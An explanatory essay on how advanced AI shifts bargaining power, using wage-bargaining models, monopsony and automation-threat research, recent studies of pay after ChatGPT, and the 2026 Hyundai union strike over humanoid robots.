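# How advanced AI changes the bargaining power of workers, citizens and poorer countries

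## What bargaining power is and where it comes from

Bargaining power is a party's ability to get a larger share of what an agreement produces. Workers use it when they settle pay and hours with an employer. Citizens use it, less visibly, when a government needs their taxes, votes or military service and gives something in return. Governments of poorer countries use it with lenders, mining companies and richer states. In most of these relationships, one side needs the deal less, and that side tends to get the better terms.

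AI can give people with little power more of it in one relationship and less in another. A call-centre worker may use a chatbot to find an error in a hospital bill and persuade the hospital to drop the charge, while the worker's employer may use a similar chatbot to answer calls. The worker then has more bargaining power with the hospital but less with the employer, and the job probably matters more than the bill.

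How far these effects go depends on what AI can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the testing organisation METR, reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. On METR's original tests, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete, measured by how long people need for them, doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models' judgment lags behind, and the same article reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Everyday work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that the tasks models reliably finish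 inside OpenAI and Google are 33 to 41 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates imply.

### Outside options and the surplus

An outside option is what a party gets if the two sides fail to agree. For a worker, it might be the pay from the next-best job, or unemployment benefit. For an employer, it is what the firm can earn with the post empty or filled by someone else. The surplus is what an agreement produces beyond the two outside options combined. If there is no surplus, at least one side does better by walking away.

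Economists usually describe the division of a surplus with a formula that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. For a wage w it reads:

w = a + b(y − a − e)

Here y is the output of the job, a is the worker's outside option, e is the employer's outside option, and b is the worker's share of the surplus, a number between 0 and 1. The worker gets a plus the fraction b of whatever the agreement adds. The formula gives the wage w that maximizes the product (w − a)^b × (y − w − e)^(1−b), where the first bracket is the worker's gain, the second is the employer's, and the exponents weight them. At the maximum, b/(w − a) equals (1 − b)/(y − w − e), and solving for w gives the formula above.

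Suppose a job produces output of 100 (y = 100). The worker could earn 40 elsewhere (a = 40), the employer gets nothing if the post stays empty (e = 0), and the two split the surplus evenly (b = 0.5). The surplus is 60, so the wage is 40 + 30 = 70 and the employer keeps 30. The worker earns 30 more than they could elsewhere. Economists call this difference a worker rent, and it is what the worker stands to lose in a dispute.

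In this example, pay can change even if the worker negotiates no better or worse. If the outside job paid 50 instead of 40, the wage would rise to 75. If the outside job still paid 40 but a tougher negotiator raised b from 0.5 to 0.6, the wage would be 76. Kudoh (2025), in lecture notes on labour economics, calls b "exogenous" bargaining power, because the economist simply assumes it, and the outside option "endogenous" bargaining power. An employer who could have a machine do the job has an e above zero, and that automation threat lowers the wage even if the employer never installs the machine.

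AI can raise or lower a worker's outside option. Many people who lose ordinary jobs fall back on driving for a platform such as Uber, and The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) describes automation as dismantling that safety net. Uber warns that robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers over the long run. If the value of such a fallback falls from 40 to 30, the wage in the example drops to 65, even for workers who have never driven for Uber. But OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related freelance projects. Both companies profit from such work, and the bigger projects raise the outside option, *a*, only for people who can win them.

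Skillman (2022), in *The Nash bargaining solution in labor market analysis*, notes that neither of the formula's two usual justifications fits the practice of using outside options as the fallback, and builds a model of matching and bargaining to provide a better justification. The problem is that an outside option matters only if someone might take it. If both sides earn nothing while they bargain and are equally patient, they split the 100 evenly and the worker gets 50. An outside job at 40 then changes nothing, because the worker is already doing better than that, while one at 60 forces the employer to pay 60. In this version, improving an outside option does not raise the wage if the option still pays less than 50. The simpler formula is still a good guide to the direction of a change, but less so to its size.

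### When the employer names the wage

Many workers never negotiate. The employer names a wage, and the applicant takes it or keeps looking. The employer is then limited by the number of people who would leave or never apply if the wage were lower.

Monopsony power is an employer's ability to pay less without losing many workers. Employers can have a lot of it even in a town with many of them, though the word suggests a single buyer of labour. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026), a review of the research, defines it by how a firm's workforce responds when that firm alone changes its pay. The measure is an elasticity, the percentage change in staff for each one percent change in the wage. With an elasticity of 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10% loses 20% of its workforce, whereas in a perfectly competitive market it would lose all of its workers.

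Across 73 studies, the median elasticity is 1.9 and the mean is 3.0. If the supply of workers were an employer's only constraint, the most profitable wage would be η/(1 + η) times what one more worker brings in, where η is the elasticity. A worker who brings in 100 would get about 67 at an elasticity of 2, and 75 at an elasticity of 3. Actual pay can differ a good deal from this, since employers also face minimum wages, ideas of fairness and workers who slack off when they feel underpaid. Estimates from experiments average about 2, while those from studies that follow firms through sudden changes in demand for their products average about 4. Caldwell and colleagues cite research that puts the elasticity at 1 to 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run, presumably because people need time to move.

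Researchers often observe only who leaves a firm, so they measure the separation elasticity, which is how strongly workers' rate of leaving responds to pay. If a 10% pay cut raises that rate by 10%, the elasticity has a size of 1. Researchers then double the elasticity to approximate the full response of the firm's workforce to pay, because lower pay also discourages people from joining. Doubling is strictly valid only if the firm is neither growing nor shrinking and some further assumptions hold. A smaller response means the employer has more power.

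Employers can have this power because there are few of them, because workers know of only some of the jobs they could get, or because workers value jobs differently. A worker who likes the commute, the hours or the colleagues may not leave for a slightly better wage. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, list practical difficulties of switching jobs, such as arranging new childcare and changing health insurance plans. A determined person can overcome these, but together they weaken competition for workers. Caldwell and colleagues think that differences between jobs are probably the largest source of employers' power. If they are right, an AI tool that finds vacancies deals with a real problem but perhaps not the main one, since it can tell a nurse about a better-paid post forty miles away but can't shorten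 the commute.

### Six sources of leverage

People bargain over more than wages. Citizens and countries also have the sources of leverage that workers use to bargain over wages, but in different forms.

| Source | Worker | Citizen | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of withdrawal | Stops working | Stops paying tax or serving | Stops supplying minerals, labour or market access |
| Exit | Takes another job | Emigrates or moves wealth abroad | Turns to another lender, buyer or ally |
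| Collective action | Joins a union or a strike | Joins a party, protest or boycott | Joins a bloc of countries |
| Information and skill | Knows the going rate; is hard to replace | Knows their rights and what officials do | Has experts who can read a contract |
| Votes and law | Minimum wage, dismissal rules | Elections, courts | Treaties, votes in international bodies |
| Force | Sabotage, now rare | Revolt; soldiers who refuse orders | Control of territory and borders |

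The cost of withdrawal is what the other side loses if a group stops working, paying, fighting or supplying. In the wage example it is 30, the part of the output that the employer keeps. For some groups it is far larger than you would expect from their pay or numbers. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on AI and political power, argues that although services make up about 80% of France's economy, strikes in the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country. On this argument, office workers benefit from the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers. The essay concedes that the claim is hard to falsify.

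Withdrawal rarely works when one person does it alone. The same essay sums up political power as the capacity for violence or necessary work, combined with the ability to coordinate. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they could seldom act together because they were poor, scattered and illiterate. Collective action is therefore more a condition for using other sources of bargaining power than a source itself. A group can lose its leverage if better surveillance keeps it from coordinating, even when its work is as necessary as before.

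Information is also a source of bargaining power. Caldwell and colleagues describe research in which workers whose former colleagues had moved to growing firms got higher wages and quit more often, apparently because they heard about better jobs. Workers also know better than their employers how hard they are trying. Bivens and Zipperer, following the economist Samuel Bowles, explain that an employer can respond by monitoring workers closely or by paying them enough that losing the job would hurt. Both cost money, so if AI can monitor workers cheaply, employers have one less reason to pay well.

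Votes and law can override the other sources. A minimum wage can make an employer pay workers everything they bring in, even if, without the law, it could cut their pay and not lose them all. Bivens and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a research group in Washington, argue that law and institutions, much more than technology, decide who gains from progress. They blame the weak growth of American wages since 1979 on the decline of unions, an eroding minimum wage and long stretches of high unemployment, noting that wages grew well during the internet boom of the late 1990s, when unemployment was low. The EPI (2026) has since made the same argument about AI. Britain's union federation, the TUC, makes a similar case, citing the Nordic countries, where workers have more say over technology and firms are among the heaviest adopters of AI. This is a correlation, and the TUC has a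 stake in the argument, but it is evidence against the idea that strong unions must keep AI out.

The history is persuasive about the technologies it covers, but all of them left employers needing large numbers of people, and a union's power depends on that need. Law may depend on it too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people take deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because economies and states cannot run without human work. It argues that the need for human work also supports the deliberate action, so AI that did nearly all the work would weaken both. Bivens and Zipperer treat bargaining power largely as something governments can restore. The two views differ on whether governments would still have reason to restore it if AI did nearly all the work.

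Workers rely mostly on being able to stop work or leave their jobs, backed by unions and employment law. Citizens rely on votes and law, and less directly on the state's need for their taxes and the threat of revolt. A poorer country has weaker law to appeal to and little force it can use against a rich one, so it depends heavily on what it supplies and on having more than one possible partner.

### A smaller share and a worse life

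A group can lose bargaining power and still grow richer. Suppose AI doubles the output in the wage example to 200, while the worker's share of the surplus falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The wage becomes 40 + 0.3 × 160 = 88. The worker earns 18 more but takes home 44% of the output instead of 70%. If the worker's share of the surplus had stayed at 0.5, the wage would have been 120, which is only 60% of the output. So a fall in the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, does not by itself prove that workers have lost bargaining power.

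Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School gave Quartz (2026) the example of a junior associate at a law firm who could once demand 20% of billable hours but now bills more and takes 10%, because the firm could use AI instead. The associate earns more only if billings have more than doubled.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises wages but lowers labour's share of income, because output grows faster than pay. In the model, wages fall only if AI can replace labour more easily than existing estimates suggest, and those estimates may be a poor guide to much more capable systems. Something similar has already happened without AI. Bivens and Zipperer think that the typical American worker's small pay rises since 1979 would have been even smaller, and perhaps negative, without new technology, even as that worker's bargaining position got worse.

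In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and purchasing power but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment because land and energy go to the highest bidder. If a household's income doubles while others' incomes grow tenfold, it may be able to afford more of nearly everything else but no longer be able to afford housing.

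Being disempowered means having little say over terms that others set. Disempowered people can still be comfortable. A pensioner on a generous state income, for example, has very little power if the government can halve that income next year and has no reason to fear the pensioner's reaction. People can also be disempowered while keeping the formal right to decide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic risks, describes a path on which formal authority persists after effective influence has gone. Delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people, because they often keep the means to take those decisions back. A shareholder who leaves everything to a manager still has power if she can dismiss that manager.

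## How the option to automate affects pay

How much the option to automate lowers wages depends on what the AI costs. In the wage example, the job produces 100, the worker could earn 40 elsewhere, and an even split of the surplus gives a wage of 70. Suppose an AI system can produce the same 100 at a cost of 70. The employer could then earn 30 without the worker, so the surplus from employing the worker shrinks from 60 to 30. The wage falls to 40 + 15 = 55, even though the worker keeps the job and is as productive as before.

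If the AI costs 50, the employer could earn 50 without the worker. Hiring the worker then creates a surplus of 10, and the wage is 45. If the AI costs 35, the employer could earn 65 without the worker, and the worker could earn 40 elsewhere. Together that is 105, more than the 100 the job produces, so no wage suits both sides and the employer automates.

| Case | Output with the worker | Employer's outside option | Surplus | Wage |
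|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| AI does the job at a cost of 70 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| AI does the job at a cost of 50 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| AI does the job at a cost of 35 | 100 | 65 | −5 | No deal |
| AI helps the worker and cannot replace them | 160 | 0 | 120 | 100 |
| AI helps the worker, but could also produce 100 alone at a cost of 70 | 160 | 30 | 90 | 85 |

When AI can produce exactly what the worker produces, output drops out of the formula. If c is the cost of the AI, the employer's outside option is y − c, and the wage becomes:

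w = a + b(c − a)

If the worker and the employer evenly split the gain from hiring the worker instead of using the AI, the worker earns the midpoint between the pay of the outside job and the cost of the AI. Working harder or better doesn't raise pay unless the AI can't match it. The cost of the AI also caps pay, because an employer who can get the work done for 50 has no reason to pay a person 60.

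AI can also raise pay. If it lifts the worker's output to 160 but cannot do the job alone, the surplus is 120 and the wage rises from 70 to 100. Many jobs probably combine the two cases. In the last row of the table, the worker faces a threat of automation but still earns 15 more than before AI. This is because AI adds 60 to what the employer gets with the worker and only 30 to what the employer gets without the worker. As long as the outside job pays the same, the wage rises if the first gain is larger than the second and falls if it is smaller.

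The outside job may also pay less, since other employers can buy the same AI. If it pays 30 instead of 40, a worker facing an AI that costs 70 earns 50 instead of 55. If the AI costs 35, the worker keeps the job at 32.50, whereas no deal was possible when the outside job paid 40. So steady employment doesn't show that workers have kept their bargaining power, because their pay may have fallen far enough to keep them employed.

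The threat to automate also has to be credible, meaning that the employer might actually carry it out. If the employer would keep 50 of the 100 it divides with the worker, an AI that would leave it with 30 doesn't change the wage, but one that would leave it with 55 lowers the wage from 50 to 45. Expensive AI may therefore affect pay less than the simple formula suggests, while cheap AI lowers pay with or without the credibility requirement.

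### A model of hiring and automation

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, build the automation threat into a model of the whole economy. Their earlier draft, *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020), sets out how a firm decides each quarter what to do with an unfilled post:

1. The firm learns what it would cost to automate the post. The cost varies at random, and the firm automates if it is less than the gain, which is the value of an automated post minus the value of a vacancy.
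2. If automating costs too much, the firm advertises for a worker. Searching costs money and may fail.
3. If the search fails, the firm still has the vacancy and may automate it next quarter.
4. If the search succeeds, the firm and the worker split the surplus evenly. The firm's outside option in these talks is the value of going back to having a vacancy.

The value of a vacancy, V, is:

V = −k + qJ + (1 − q)D[pA + (1 − p)V′]

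Here k is the cost of advertising, q is the chance of finding a worker, and J is the value to the firm of a post held by a worker. If the search fails, the firm has a chance p of automating the post next quarter, which makes it worth A. Otherwise the firm holds a vacancy worth V′. D discounts these future values. In the model's steady state the wage rises with J − V, so pay falls as V, the value of a vacancy, rises. Cheaper or better robots raise V even for a firm that goes on to hire a person.

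In the standard model of job search, firms keep creating vacancies until a vacancy is worth nothing, so the firm has no fallback of this kind. Leduc and Liu make vacancies costly to create, so a vacancy keeps some value. Robots in their model can fill vacancies but can't replace workers who already have the job. A version in which firms could also automate existing jobs fitted the data much worse.

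The option to automate has a second effect, which helps workers. Opening a post is less risky if a robot can fill it when the firm can't find a worker, so firms open more posts, and people fill some of them. Under Leduc and Liu's estimates, automation adds to employment in a boom and holds back wages. Robots are worth more when business is good, so the threat of automation is greatest when workers could normally ask for a raise. In US data from 1985 to 2018, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fluctuated about 40 times as much as real wages. The model reproduces this, but without automation the ratio fluctuates only about 9 times as much as wages.

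In the draft, Leduc and Liu also test whether automation has the same effects as making workers worse negotiators. They switch automation off and halve the worker's share of the surplus, b, from 0.5 to 0.25. Employment then swings less than it does with automation. When they simulate a boom that starts with people and firms placing more value on future income, wages rise in this version but fall in the version with automation. As the wage formula would suggest, giving employers a better fallback has different effects from reducing workers' share of the surplus.

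The share of US business income going to workers fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018, according to Leduc and Liu's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (San Francisco Fed, 2019). In their model, the share would have been about 59.5% at the end of 2018 if automation had stayed at its long-run average, so automation above that average accounts for half of the fall.

Leduc and Liu's result comes from a model fitted to data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity. They infer from these data how much firms automated, and use no data on robots in the estimation. If weaker unions also made pay lag behind productivity, their estimate of automation's effect could include some of the unions' effect.

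### Why well-paid jobs go first

In the examples so far, workers accept lower pay rather than lose their jobs. Often pay can't fall, because a union contract or a professional licence keeps it high, or because the employer pays well to keep people motivated. The employer may then automate jobs even though keeping them would have left both sides better off.

Suppose two workers each produce 100 and could each earn 40 elsewhere. One earns 70 and the other 45, and neither wage can change. A machine can do either job for 60. The employer replaces the worker who earns 70, saving 10, and keeps the one who earns 45. The replaced worker takes a job paying 40 and loses 30. If the worker also produces 40 there, the economy has spent 60 on a machine to free up labour worth 40, and is 20 poorer.

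Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, call this loss rent dissipation. A firm compares the cost of a machine with the wage it pays, including any worker rent. But society gains only if the machine costs less than the value of what the worker could produce in another job. When the machine's cost falls between that value and the wage, automation is profitable for the firm but wasteful for society. Even if new machines are equally good at well-paid and badly paid tasks, firms will use them more on tasks where workers earn large rents, because they save more there.

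Leaving out competition between groups of workers, Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for the change in a group's average wage is:

change in wage = (1/λ) × output growth − (1/λ) × δ − (r − 1) × δ

All changes are proportional. δ is the share of the group's work that firms automate, and λ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. The first term is positive because automation makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for all workers. The second term is the loss from having fewer tasks to do. The third term is the loss of rents, where r compares the pay premium in the automated jobs with the group's average premium. If firms automate 10% of a group's work and the premium factor in those jobs is 1.3 times the average, the third term alone cuts the group's average wage by 3%.

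Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation in the United States from 1980 to 2016 pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives. They attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between demographic groups over the period to automation. Lower demand for the exposed groups' labour accounts for 42 of those percentage points, and the loss of the extra pay accounts for the other 10.

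Cost savings from automation raised total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by an estimated 3% over 36 years. Rent dissipation cancelled 60–90% of that, leaving a net gain of 0.3% to 1.3%. By these estimates, much of what employers saved on labour came at workers' expense, and the economy as a whole gained very little.

It is hard to tell whether a well-paid worker earns a rent or is just unusually skilled. Acemoglu and Restrepo use several signs of rents, such as how much pay people lose after a layoff and how rarely they quit a kind of job. They also find, as their theory predicts, that wages within the groups most exposed to automation fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles. Workers at the bottom had no rents to lose, and machines couldn't do some of the best-paid tasks at the top. So automation widened the gaps between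 groups and narrowed them within the exposed groups. If a growing reward for skill had been the only cause, inequality should have grown within those groups too.

These estimates concern industrial robots and business software. They carry over to AI where pay is slow to adjust, and there AI should hurt workers mainly through lost jobs. Where employers can lower the pay they offer, AI should hurt workers mainly through lower wages.

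### Do unions make the threat worse?

Unions can win workers more than they could earn elsewhere, which gives employers a reason to automate, but they can also stop employers from using the threat of automation to hold down pay. There seems to be evidence for both effects.

*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) compares US wages across occupations using survey data and an index of how easily machines could do each job. The threat of automation lowers wages even where firms haven't adopted the technology, and the effect is larger where unions are stronger. Workers also earn less for their experience in an occupation when it is under threat.

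*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) studies German manufacturing from 1998 to 2018 and finds that employers have more power where unions are weaker. It measures that power by the markdown, which is what one more unit of labour brings in divided by its wage. The average plant's markdown is 1.27, so workers receive about 79 cents of each extra euro they bring in. Only 7% of manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, but workers at the others might still fear them, so the study looks at whole districts. The threat in each district depends on the share of its workforce in the car industry, where most of the robots are. To separate the effect of robots from local economic conditions, the study predicts German robot use from robot use in six other European countries.

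Across all workers and districts, robots have practically no effect on markdowns. The effect is clear only for workers doing routine tasks in East German districts with low union coverage, where one more robot per thousand workers raises the markdown by 0.05. A typical routine worker would then be paid about 83 cents of each extra euro they bring in, down from 87. In districts with high coverage, the estimate is about a tenth as large and statistically insignificant.

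Byambasuren split the data into twelve groups by region, union coverage and type of worker, and with that many groups, a striking result in one is more likely to be due to chance. The result holds up in several checks but becomes statistically uncertain under the stricter of two tests once Byambasuren adds robots from other industries. The effects on wages themselves are mostly insignificant.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose workers with a union get 80% of the surplus and workers without one get 30%. Before AI, they earn 88 and 58. When an AI that costs 70 arrives, pay falls to 64 with the union and 49 without. Union members lose 24 and the others lose 9, because members were getting a larger share of the surplus that the AI reduces, but members are still better paid. Arnoud's result would fit this pattern if American unions raised pay without having much control over technology.

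German workers have more of that control. Works councils, which are elected bodies of employees, share in many management decisions, and most unions negotiate for a whole industry in a region. If these institutions make it harder to replace people, an AI that costs 70 might improve the employer's outside option by only 10 instead of 30. The union members in the example would then lose 8 rather than 24. Whether a union makes its members more vulnerable to automation seems to depend on whether it can influence the employer's choice of technology as well as pay, though neither study tests this directly.

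### Pay and job moves since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on generative AI comes from *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, August 2026). The paper uses a US government survey of pay by occupation and industry, which runs to 2025, and data up to June 2026 from Revelio, a company that compiles online résumés, professional profiles and job adverts. Both samples cover industries that rely on office and knowledge work, such as finance, information and professional services.

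Azar and colleagues measure each occupation's exposure with an index of the share of its tasks that a language model can do or speed up. They compare how pay changed in more and less exposed occupations after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The comparisons are within the same industry and year in the government data, and within the same firm and year in Revelio's data. The results below compare an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th.

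| Outcome | Change in highly exposed jobs relative to less exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, all workers, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job adverts, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Employment | No detectable change |
| Share of workers leaving their employer each year | −3.0 percentage points |
| Share moving straight to another job | −2.8 percentage points |
| Share leaving for a long spell without work | No significant change |

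The fall in moves to another job equals 29% of the rate before ChatGPT. People in exposed occupations mostly stayed employed, but fewer of them found a better offer or took one. In the wage formula, that looks like a worse outside option.

By 2026, starting pay had fallen most for junior staff, by about 7.5%, compared with 3.2% for mid-level staff. The small fall for senior staff could be due to chance. Junior workers over 40 had the largest estimated fall, so youth doesn't explain the difference. Job changes, however, fell in every age group and at every level, including among senior staff.

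Azar and colleagues also estimate the separation elasticity, which is smaller where employers have more power. To avoid confusing cause and effect when an employer raises pay because staff are already leaving, they predict a worker's pay from how generously the same firm pays people in other occupations. The elasticity fell from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 2.9 afterwards in the most exposed fifth of the range, and by much less at lower levels of exposure.

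If the supply of workers were an employer's only constraint, these elasticities, once doubled, would mean that workers in the most exposed group earned about 91 of every 100 they brought in before ChatGPT, and about 85 after. Azar and colleagues present these figures as an illustration, not an estimate of what employers actually withhold. Highly exposed workers are still the most likely to leave over pay, but by a much smaller margin than before.

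The finding doesn't prove that employers gained power beyond the effect of weaker demand. Firms may want less of the work that AI can do, or have become choosier, or workers may struggle to move into less exposed occupations. In each case workers have fewer other jobs to turn to, so employers can offer less without losing them.

Other changes after 2022 could also have affected pay, and some hit office workers in particular. Interest rates rose, firms shed staff they had hired in the pandemic, and many office jobs could be done from home. Azar and colleagues control for how suitable each occupation is for remote work, which hardly changes the result. They also compare jobs within the same firm and year, which removes anything that affected the whole firm. Their most demanding test compares jobs within the same detailed occupation and removes shocks to that occupation in each firm and each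 city. The fall in pay is larger in this test. A shock that followed AI exposure even more closely could still distort their estimate.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Azar and colleagues weight the government data to make high- and low-exposure occupations more comparable. Without those weights, the estimate is about a quarter as large, though still negative and statistically significant. Revelio also models starting pay from several sources instead of observing it directly, but advertised pay, which it does observe, fell as well.

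The data also don't show which firms use AI. The index measures what AI could do, so the results can't separate firms that automated from firms that could have but didn't. The results also only compare pay in exposed jobs with pay in other jobs, so pay in exposed jobs may have fallen or may just have grown more slowly.

Learning to use AI helps individual workers, but perhaps not workers as a group. Those who list generative AI skills on their profiles have starting pay 8–9% higher than comparable colleagues, yet starting pay is lower where more of the workforce lists those skills. This pattern is consistent with a skill being worth less once everyone has it, but people choose which skills to learn and advertise, so the skills may not be what causes the differences in pay.

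### Fewer young workers, the same base pay

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that the adjustment to AI came through employment rather than base pay. Their data, from the payroll company ADP, cover between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026.

They find no widespread loss of jobs either. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% after November 2022, while their employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others. In July 2025 this gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. It arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them.

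The job losses are in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This roughly matches the split in the first table between rows where AI replaces the worker and rows where it helps.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap narrows when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is wider in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

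Part of the disagreement with Azar and colleagues comes from what each team measures. Employers can lower advertised pay much more easily than the salaries of existing staff, so new offers should show a change first. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Azar and colleagues also find a fall in pay in the government survey, which covers existing staff. The samples also differ. The ADP panel includes all kinds of industries, has few very small firms, and excludes any firm that closed or left ADP during the period.

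The theory allows for both results. An employer that can't or won't cut pay may respond to cheaper AI by not hiring, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, while one that can may keep hiring at lower pay. Both studies also find that movement into exposed jobs has slowed. If firms hire fewer juniors and fewer people change employer, workers who have a job find it harder to threaten to leave, whatever has happened to their base pay so far.

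### Institutions or technology?

The German evidence gives some support to the Economic Policy Institute's view that institutions explain workers' losses much more than technology does. Germany is one of the world's leading users of industrial robots, yet Byambasuren finds that markdowns in its manufacturing have fallen since 1997, and fell sharply after 2009. Evidently, robots don't always make employers more powerful. But the share of German workers covered by collective agreements also fell (in western Germany, from 68% in 1998 to 48% in 2018), so union coverage can't explain the trend by itself either.

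Institutions alone also don't easily explain the path of the American labour share. It stayed around 63% from 1985 to 2000, when unions were already in decline, and fell only afterwards. The institute could reply that about half of the fall came during the Great Recession, when high unemployment left workers with little leverage. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates are compatible with both explanations, since automation accounts for about half of the rise in inequality between groups, mostly by lowering demand for certain kinds of work.

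Azar and colleagues' results are harder to explain by institutions alone. Their comparisons remove the effects of changes that apply to a whole city or firm, such as a change in the minimum wage or in a firm's general policy on unions. Pay still fell in the more exposed occupations relative to others in the same firm. If AI is the cause, technology can weaken workers' bargaining power within a few years while institutions stay much the same.

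The two explanations are partly compatible. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, argue that technology, globalisation and other structural changes lowered the labour share mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power. They measure that power by the cost to a worker of losing a job, which depends on unemployment benefits as well as automation.

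In the wage example, institutions help to set the worker's outside option and share of the surplus, while technology sets the cost of replacing the worker. If the AI costs 70, a minimum wage of 60 raises pay from 55 to 60 and the employer still prefers the worker. If the AI costs 50, the same law leads the employer to automate. The institute's argument is therefore strongest for a period when machines were a poor or expensive substitute for most workers, and it gets weaker as AI gets cheaper. Rules about replacement itself are an exception, since a contract that forbids an employer to replace its staff with AI removes the employer's outside option however little the AI costs.

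## Strikes and union contracts over AI

Employers rarely share their earnings from AI or give up the right to automate unless refusing would cost them more. Workers can impose that cost by striking.

In the first wage example, output is 100 and pay is 70. If those are daily figures, each day of a strike costs the employer 30 and the worker 70. The side that can bear its losses longer usually gets the better terms. A strike works best when output stops, customers can neither wait nor buy elsewhere, and the strikers stay united.

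Strikes can lose their force well before AI is good enough to replace the workforce, because an employer can use it to keep part of its output going. Suppose a company normally makes a profit of 30 a day on revenue of 100, and an AI system that costs 20 a day can do half of the work. During a strike the company still earns 50 − 20 = 30 a day, as much as before. Customers might not put up with the reduced output for a year, but the employer only has to hold out until the workers' savings run out.

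Strikers are in the strongest position when customers can neither wait nor switch to a rival, because the customers then press for a settlement and the employer can pay for it by raising prices. If car buyers are willing to wait a month, the factory can make up the sales lost in a strike with overtime. If they switch to a rival, the strike hurts the employer, but some of them never return, which puts the strikers' own jobs at risk. AI gives some customers a new alternative. For example, a publisher whose translators are on strike may send the text to a chatbot. But AI has left buyers of memory chips with fewer alternatives, because it has created more demand than the chipmakers can meet.

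Strikes are hard to sustain because every striker loses pay, while workers who stay on the job also get any raise the strike wins. They are harder to sustain when union members want different things, and AI can divide a workforce by making some members more valuable and others easier to replace.

### Hyundai and the humanoid robots

Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot developed by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028, and later at other factories. In January 2026 Hyundai's Korean union warned that no robot could enter a workplace without the union's agreement, as The Korea Times reported in *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026).

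In that year's pay talks, Hyundai Motor's union demanded guaranteed jobs and working conditions in the face of AI, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. Members voted in June to authorise a strike. Lee puts support at 86%, which is the share of all members, while Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, puts it at 92%, which is the share of those who voted. Humanoid Guide's *Hyundai workers seek consent rights on Atlas deployment* reports that 86.65% of all members voted in favour, on a turnout of 94.15%.

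From mid-July the union stopped work for a few hours at a time, and on 21 August it held its first full-day strike in ten years. Each of the two shifts struck for 60 hours in total, so the lines stood still for 120 hours. The Investor cites industry estimates of 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in lost sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, in The Korea Times, gives a figure of more than 1 trillion won. Both figures overstate the damage to profits, because Hyundai saved on wages and materials and could make up some of the sales later.

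Hyundai Motor and its union reached a tentative wage agreement on 25 August, and members ratified it on 31 August with 61.55% of the vote, according to *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor* (Choi, 2026).

| Issue | Union's demand | Final deal |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won (about $72) more |
| Bonus | 30% of the previous year's net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
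| Retirement age | Higher than the current 60 | 65, if the law changes |
| AI and robots | Guaranteed jobs; no robots without the union's agreement | Information about new projects, and talks about employment |

Hyundai agreed to share information about new projects with its union, respond jointly with the union to changes in the industry, and discuss employment when it rolls out new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), which draws on a copy of the agreement seen by Reuters. The union did not get a veto, so Hyundai can still install robots over its objections. Learning of a plan early could still help the union, because it could demand retraining or strike before the robots arrive.

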